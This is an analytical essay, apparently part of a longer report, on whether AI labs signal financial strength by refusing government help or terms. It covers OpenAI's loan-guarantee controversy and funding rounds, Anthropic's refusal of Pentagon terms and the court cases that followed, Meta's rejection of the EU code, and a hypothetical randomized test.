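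The letter's main financial request was a tax credit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to extend a 35% credit for chip manufacturing to other parts of the AI supply chain. OpenAI also wanted grants, loans and loan guarantees, but Latitude Media reports that these were for industries where Chinese investment distorts the market, such as copper. The table compares these requests with Friar's remark and the only guarantee talks that Altman said had taken place.

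| Support | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| 35% tax credit | Builders of AI data centres, and makers of AI servers and electrical grid parts |
| Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | American manufacturers, including makers of grid parts |
| Loan guarantees that Altman said OpenAI had discussed | Companies building chip factories in the United States |
| Friar's backstop | OpenAI and other companies borrowing to buy chips for data centres |

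Altman's denial was therefore consistent with the October letter. He rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, whereas the letter asked for a tax credit for data centres and guarantees for manufacturers. But his denial differed from what Friar had said the day before, and from a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support companies building AI infrastructure, which would include OpenAI itself.

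Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quotes that request in a letter to Altman and points out that he turned down help for OpenAI but not loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole (Warren, 2026). An earlier letter of hers, published by the committee, went further and said OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its commercial data centres. The wording she quotes in 2026 is narrower and concerns the expansion of American manufacturing.

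Help for the whole industry could still be worth a lot to OpenAI. If the full cost of a $10 billion data centre qualified for the tax credit, its builder would save $3.5 billion. Claiming the credit would carry little stigma, because rich companies such as Google and Microsoft would claim it too. Asking for a guarantee reveals more about a company's finances, because a guarantee is worth most to a borrower that might default.

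Altman also suggested that the US government consider a "national reserve of computing power", according to Asianet Newsable. Such a reserve would give the government its own computing power but would not by itself make taxpayers responsible for OpenAI's debts.

### Why the denial proved little

Nobody had offered OpenAI a guarantee, so it could not prove its strength by refusing one. A struggling lab facing the same criticism would probably have issued the same denial.

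Friar's original remark was somewhat more informative, because a lab that can already borrow cheaply has less use for a guarantee. But any lab would like cheaper loans, and investors already knew that OpenAI's spending plans far exceeded its income. In his post, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025.

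That revenue forecast was better evidence than the denial, because investors could soon check it and OpenAI risked embarrassment if the forecast was wrong. In January 2026 Friar said that OpenAI had passed $20 billion, according to a Reuters report that Warren cites.

The White House's response may have mattered to lenders because it made a government rescue look less likely. Matt Calkins, head of the software company Appian, told Quartz that Altman seemed to be making deals with so many partners that they wouldn't want OpenAI to fail. Lenders who expected a government rescue would have charged OpenAI less for loans, so by ruling one out, Sacks could have raised its borrowing costs without making anyone think worse of its technology or finances. The bailout model leaves this out because its investors aren't guessing whether the government will step in later.

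AFP reported that Friar's remarks alarmed investors and quoted a popular finance account on X as saying "Bad vibes all around." But OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so there was no share price to show how serious the alarm was. Investors were also already worried about how OpenAI would pay for its data centres, so it is hard to know how much of the alarm came from her remarks.

### When reassurance backfires

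Three months later, Oracle, which had agreed to sell OpenAI $300 billion of cloud computing, tried to reassure investors about OpenAI. Oracle announced on February 1, 2026 that it would raise up to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares. Its share price rose about 2% early the next day. Oracle then posted on X that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments".

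The shares began falling within minutes, from about $168, and closed at $160.06, down 2.79% on the day (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*). The venture capitalist Alex Kolicich called the post "literally bank-run language".

Reassurance can backfire because companies tend to offer it when they think people are worried. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that a supplier's biggest customer is in trouble. They expect the supplier to vouch publicly for that customer 60% of the time if it is in trouble and 10% of the time if it is sound. Out of 100 such suppliers, 6 would vouch for a troubled customer and 9 for a sound one, so investors who see the statement should raise their estimate of the chance of trouble from 10% to 40%.

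Altman's denial could have had the same effect, but it could do less harm because Friar had already led investors to ask whether OpenAI needed a guarantee.

The timing of the fall in Oracle's share price suggests that the post backfired, but other news could also explain it. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default fell by 17%, so lenders seem to have become more confident. Oracle's plan to sell new shares could explain both movements, since new shares give lenders more protection but reduce existing shareholders' stakes in the company. Investors had also learned over the weekend that a planned Nvidia investment in OpenAI had stalled.

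### How much of the $122 billion was firm?

On February 27, less than four weeks after Oracle's post, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. The round reached $122 billion in March. Investors valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, 46% more than its $500 billion valuation at the time of Friar's remark. If that remark created any stigma, it didn't stop the valuation from rising.

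However, $80 billion of the first $110 billion came from Amazon and Nvidia, which also sell computing power or chips to OpenAI. Like the suppliers that bought shares in Anthropic, they had an interest in keeping a customer funded.

The announced total may also overstate how much money OpenAI could count on. In September 2025, Nvidia said it would gradually invest $100 billion in OpenAI. By February, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying this was "never a commitment", and Nvidia contributed less than a third of that sum to the new round.

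Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a stronger claim in its podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby). He called the round "smoke and mirrors" and said OpenAI had raised only about a third of the $122 billion, or roughly $41 billion. He didn't list which payments were firm and which were conditional, so his estimate is hard to check. If he is right, investors were less committed to OpenAI than the $122 billion figure suggested. Conditional money is also least dependable when a company is in trouble, because the company is then most likely to miss the conditions.

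### The proposal to give the government 5%

In early July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $43 billion. This would be the reverse of a bailout, because OpenAI's shareholders would be giving value to the government. They could gain only if the government did something for the company in return or if the gift improved the company's reputation.

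OpenAI presented the stake as a way to share the gains from AI with the public. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes, and that the shares might go into Trump accounts, investment accounts for American children. OpenAI's stake alone would have been worth only about $125 per American. Mallaby calculated that 5% of the twelve biggest AI companies, counting firms such as Apple, would be worth a little under $20,000 for each American under 18. That is a substantial gift, but he thought it far too small to make up for worse job prospects.

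Investors who spoke to Axios were sceptical. Some thought the proposal looked like a "PR stunt", and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win the administration's favour. That favour could be valuable because the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A government that owned part of the company would also have a financial interest in allowing their release.

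Mallaby thought that OpenAI was in financial trouble and that it wanted to show investors Washington was on its side. He argued that they would be more willing to buy its shares when it listed if they expected the government to steer contracts towards it. He pointed out that after the government took a stake in Intel, the commerce secretary lobbied other technology companies on Intel's behalf. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, disagreed that OpenAI was in financial trouble, saying it had plenty of access to capital.

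Mallaby's two explanations can both be true. Investors would value OpenAI less if they took the proposal as a sign of trouble and more if they expected government contracts, so even a clear change in its valuation would show only which effect was larger.

Whether offering shares suggests weakness depends on which labs gain most from the government's favour. Suppose investors can't tell a lab worth $1.5 trillion from one worth $500 billion. A 5% stake costs the stronger lab's shareholders $75 billion and the weaker lab's $25 billion. If the government's favour is worth $40 billion to either lab, only the weaker one gains by offering the stake, so the offer is a sign of weakness. But the stronger lab may have more sales to lose when the government delays a release. If favour is worth 6% of each lab's value, both gain by offering 5%, and investors can't tell from the offer which is stronger.

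David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a government stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". But OpenAI had approached officials itself and wanted its rivals to give up shares too, so a stake would not show that officials had picked it over other labs.

Axios described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably require an act of Congress. No known report since July shows that the government accepted the stake or that any other lab agreed to give one. Investors therefore have not seen how the government would behave as OpenAI's shareholder.

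### Where OpenAI's funding stands

OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially to go public. *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the listing could come as early as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. By September the company was seeking private money instead. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

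They settled much nearer the investors' figure. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received $11 billion by November 6, with SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX among the investors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI had raised $15 billion by November 12.

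According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the new funding could total $20 billion, and OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027. Even $20 billion would cover only about 3% of the $665 billion in chip and data centre commitments that OpenAI reportedly had in July.

How disappointing the round was depends on what OpenAI first asked for. Press reports said it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and two investors told Reuters it had sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, notes that Friar disputed this and said the higher figure came from a media report. She also said the price was almost 50% higher than in March. The comparison is fair if the $1.25 trillion excludes the new money, as Ehsan says, because the $852 billion valuation from March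 included the money raised then.

The discount doesn't look like a penalty for asking for government help. AI shares had been falling, and both Ehsan and *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), by 金融界 on a Chinese financial site, connect that fall with the smaller round. Investors had also lowered the valuation they expected for Anthropic's listing by 25%, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI got 11–17% less than its reported asking prices. If asking for help had put investors off OpenAI, its valuation should have fallen by more than Anthropic's.

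The comparison is rough because an asking price is partly a bargaining position. OpenAI also fell short of its reported fundraising target and Anthropic did not, but this has simpler explanations than a remark Friar had withdrawn a year earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its growth had slowed in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, hadn't published its accounts.

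## Has refusing government terms helped an AI lab raise money?

When Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI didn't want a government guarantee, he gave up nothing, because nobody had offered one. Three months later Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and lost government business as a result. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about two and a half times as much as in February. This is weak evidence that refusing government help attracts investors, because the Pentagon was making a demand, not offering help, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled over the same months, which may explain the higher valuation.

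### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic already supplied the US military and described itself as the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. Its terms ruled out using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion on the small site Bot Mutiny, gives the dates. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

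The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

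### Why Anthropic wasn't a holdout

A holdout in the bailout model turns down money, whereas Anthropic turned down a customer's terms. The Pentagon was buying Anthropic's product, not offering to fund the company, and wanted fewer limits on how it could use the product.

Anthropic also had no lost funding that a refusal could restore. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion earlier in February.

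A refusal like this can still be a signal if it is harder for weaker labs. The contract under negotiation was worth $200 million, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of it in one year, it would have equalled only about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. A lab with revenue of $400 million would have lost half its income if that total already included the contract, or forgone a 50% increase if it didn't. Such a lab would be much more likely to give in.

 

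Refusing therefore suggests that a lab is strong enough to manage without a particular customer, but investors could already see that in Anthropic's revenue figures. In the model, a lab that refuses reveals something investors could not otherwise learn.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demands, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). If the company would have refused on principle whether it was rich or poor, investors can't infer anything about its finances from the refusal.

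Investors might expect those principles to make customers trust the company more, or they might worry that the company would turn down profitable business again. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the military ban could put off some investors and attract others.

### How much the refusal cost

Anthropic described the damage differently in court and to its customers. In court it presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

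Both statements could be true, since customers may leave out of caution even when a rule doesn't apply to them. Anthropic also had reason to stress its losses to judges and play them down to customers. The federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation, described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Roytburg reported.

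Investors who bought shares in May knew about all of this except the June announcement. They also knew that in March a federal judge in California had temporarily blocked some of the government's measures. So the May valuation can't show what investors would have paid if all of them had been in force.

Some investors openly took Anthropic's side. The Clearinghouse's record of the Washington case lists Omidyar Network, Candide Group and the Nathan Cummings Foundation among the outside parties supporting the company. But these organisations invest partly for social purposes, so their support is weak evidence of what other investors thought.

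### The $965 billion valuation

Anthropic's revenue was rising quickly before the dispute reached a crisis. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports annualised revenue of roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. Particle News reports about $14 billion in February and $47 billion at the time of the May funding round.

The table compares those figures with investors' valuations of the company. The November row uses Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, multiplied by four.

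| 2026 | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | $27 |
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| November | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |

Between February and May, revenue grew by a factor of 3.4 and the valuation by a factor of 2.5. Revenue growth is therefore more than enough to explain the higher valuation, without any reward for refusing the Pentagon.

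The table also doesn't prove that investors penalized Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. If they had still paid $27 per dollar of revenue in May, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.28 trillion, some $310 billion more than its actual valuation. But investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, because they expect its growth to slow. Nobody knows what they would have paid if Anthropic had accepted the terms.

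A modest effect in either direction would be undetectable here. If the refusal raised the valuation by 5%, investors would have paid about $19.60 per dollar of revenue without it, instead of $20.50. If it lowered the valuation by 5%, they would have paid about $21.60 without it. No one can predict that price so precisely for a company whose revenue has just tripled.

Weiss Ratings mentions investor analysis suggesting that Anthropic counts some sales through cloud companies in full, while its peers count only what they keep after the cloud company takes its share. This makes it risky to compare Anthropic's ratio with another lab's. It matters less when comparing Anthropic's own ratio over time, unless the share of sales going through those companies changed a lot.

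### What Anthropic told investors about its stance

Anthropic's share prospectus lists the company's positions on AI regulation and safety as a risk to shareholders because they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company wrote that it might face investigations or enforcement that similar rivals would not, and that it could also do worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff.

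Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon, however the court cases end. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, adds that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

These warnings show that Anthropic told investors its stance could be expensive, but they don't show how expensive or how likely the harm is. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so companies list many, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. The risk section of a prospectus also doesn't cover benefits, such as gaining customers or employees because of the refusal.

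Anthropic's plans are more informative than the warnings. Stanciuc reports that the company expects to keep speaking out about AI policy and supporting political groups. Buyers of its shares therefore had to allow for future clashes as well as the existing one.

Investors still bought into Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering, which was the largest ever, according to CBS News. By then the company had lost its appeal over the Pentagon's designation and gone through the summer's export controls, but investors paid about as much per dollar of revenue as in May. They may have thought the dispute mattered little, or the May investors may have already accounted for it.

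David Linthicum, the technology analyst Roytburg interviewed, thought in June that Anthropic was hurting itself most by fighting the government, and that the fight would hurt its future share price. The successful listing doesn't prove him wrong, since the shares might have sold for more without the fight.

### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results.

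In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process, according to the Daily Journal. In her order, she called the government's record of reasons "slim". She rejected Anthropic's claims only for some agencies whose actions had been tentative. MeriTalk reports that she refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that the government had already been under her temporary order for more than five months.

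On September 25, an appeals panel in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in the Pentagon's information systems, whether Pentagon staff or contractors had put it there.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

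### OpenAI made a deal instead

OpenAI reached a new agreement to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic's dispute began, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Readers may be tempted to compare Anthropic, which refused, with OpenAI, which agreed.

Anthropic, which refused the government's terms, grew more in valuation than OpenAI. Its valuation rose by 55% between May and November, while OpenAI's rose by 47% between March and November. Measured from February, Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled.

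But OpenAI's growth also slowed in the first half of 2026 while Anthropic's accelerated sharply, and investors would have noticed that regardless of either lab's dealings with the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether OpenAI accepted the same terms that Anthropic refused.

The timing is also a problem. OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its funding round on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, so its largest investors had probably settled their terms before they knew that OpenAI would make a deal with the Pentagon.

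### Meta and the European code

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for outside evaluation of the most powerful models in many cases, so Meta's refusal is the closest a large AI developer has come to publicly refusing an audit.

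Meta lost little by refusing. The Act applied to it anyway, and signing would have made it easier to show compliance but would not have brought in any money. Meta also pays for its AI largely out of advertising income, so it had less need than Anthropic or OpenAI to impress investors.

Meta's shares barely moved on the day it announced its decision. They rose about 11% on July 31 after strong quarterly results, which shows how easily other news can obscure a small reaction to a policy decision.

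Labs that signed had no obvious trouble raising money either. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled around the time it signed, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September. It also rose by a factor of two and a half around the time the company refused another government's terms. Rapidly growing revenue explains both increases better than either decision does.

### What would a proper test look like?

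No AI lab is known to have publicly turned down government money on better terms than investors would give it, as Ford did in 2008. But a government could create the conditions for a fair test, much as the partial lists of bank borrowers did in 1932.

Suppose the government offered 100 similar small labs computing power at half the market price. Each lab could accept or refuse, and the government would then publish a random half of the choices. The table gives invented figures for how much lab valuations in each group rose on average by the next funding round.

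| | Choice published | Choice kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70% | 60% |
| Accepted | 40% | 45% |

When labs' choices were published, those that refused government terms did better than those that accepted by 30 percentage points. Half of that gap was there even when investors didn't know what any lab had chosen, because stronger labs were more likely to refuse. The other 15 points came from investors seeing the choices, which raised results by 10 points for labs that refused and lowered them by 5 for labs that accepted.

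Labs would have to agree not to reveal their choices. Otherwise those that refused would announce it, and investors would guess that any silent lab had accepted. If the government didn't want to keep the choices secret for long, it could publish them in random order over a year or two. Researchers could then compare labs that raised money before their choice was published with labs that raised money after.

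Audits would need a separate trial because refusing one may make a lab look as if it has something to hide, while refusing cheap computing power may make it look rich.

The biggest obstacle is that there are too few labs to compare. Young companies' valuations change by very different amounts between funding rounds. If those changes had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, researchers would need about 390 labs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 labs in each group, the difference would have to be about 40 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

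Share prices offer a way around this, because they react within minutes and researchers can subtract the movement of other AI shares. Anthropic had no traded shares when it refused the Pentagon, but it does now, so the effect of a future refusal would be easier to measure. Even then, the price change would reflect both what investors learned about the company and the business they expected it to lose.

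The pending court case could help separate the effect of the punishment from the effect of the refusal. If the full appeals court overturned the designation, Anthropic would escape part of its punishment, but investors would learn nothing new about its willingness to refuse. Suppose investors had thought a win 60% likely, and Anthropic's shares rose 1% more than other AI shares after the ruling. The price would already have included 60% of the benefit, so the 1% rise would reflect the remaining 40%, and the designation must have been costing shareholders about 2.5% of the company's value. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be roughly $37 billion, far more than the $200 million contract.
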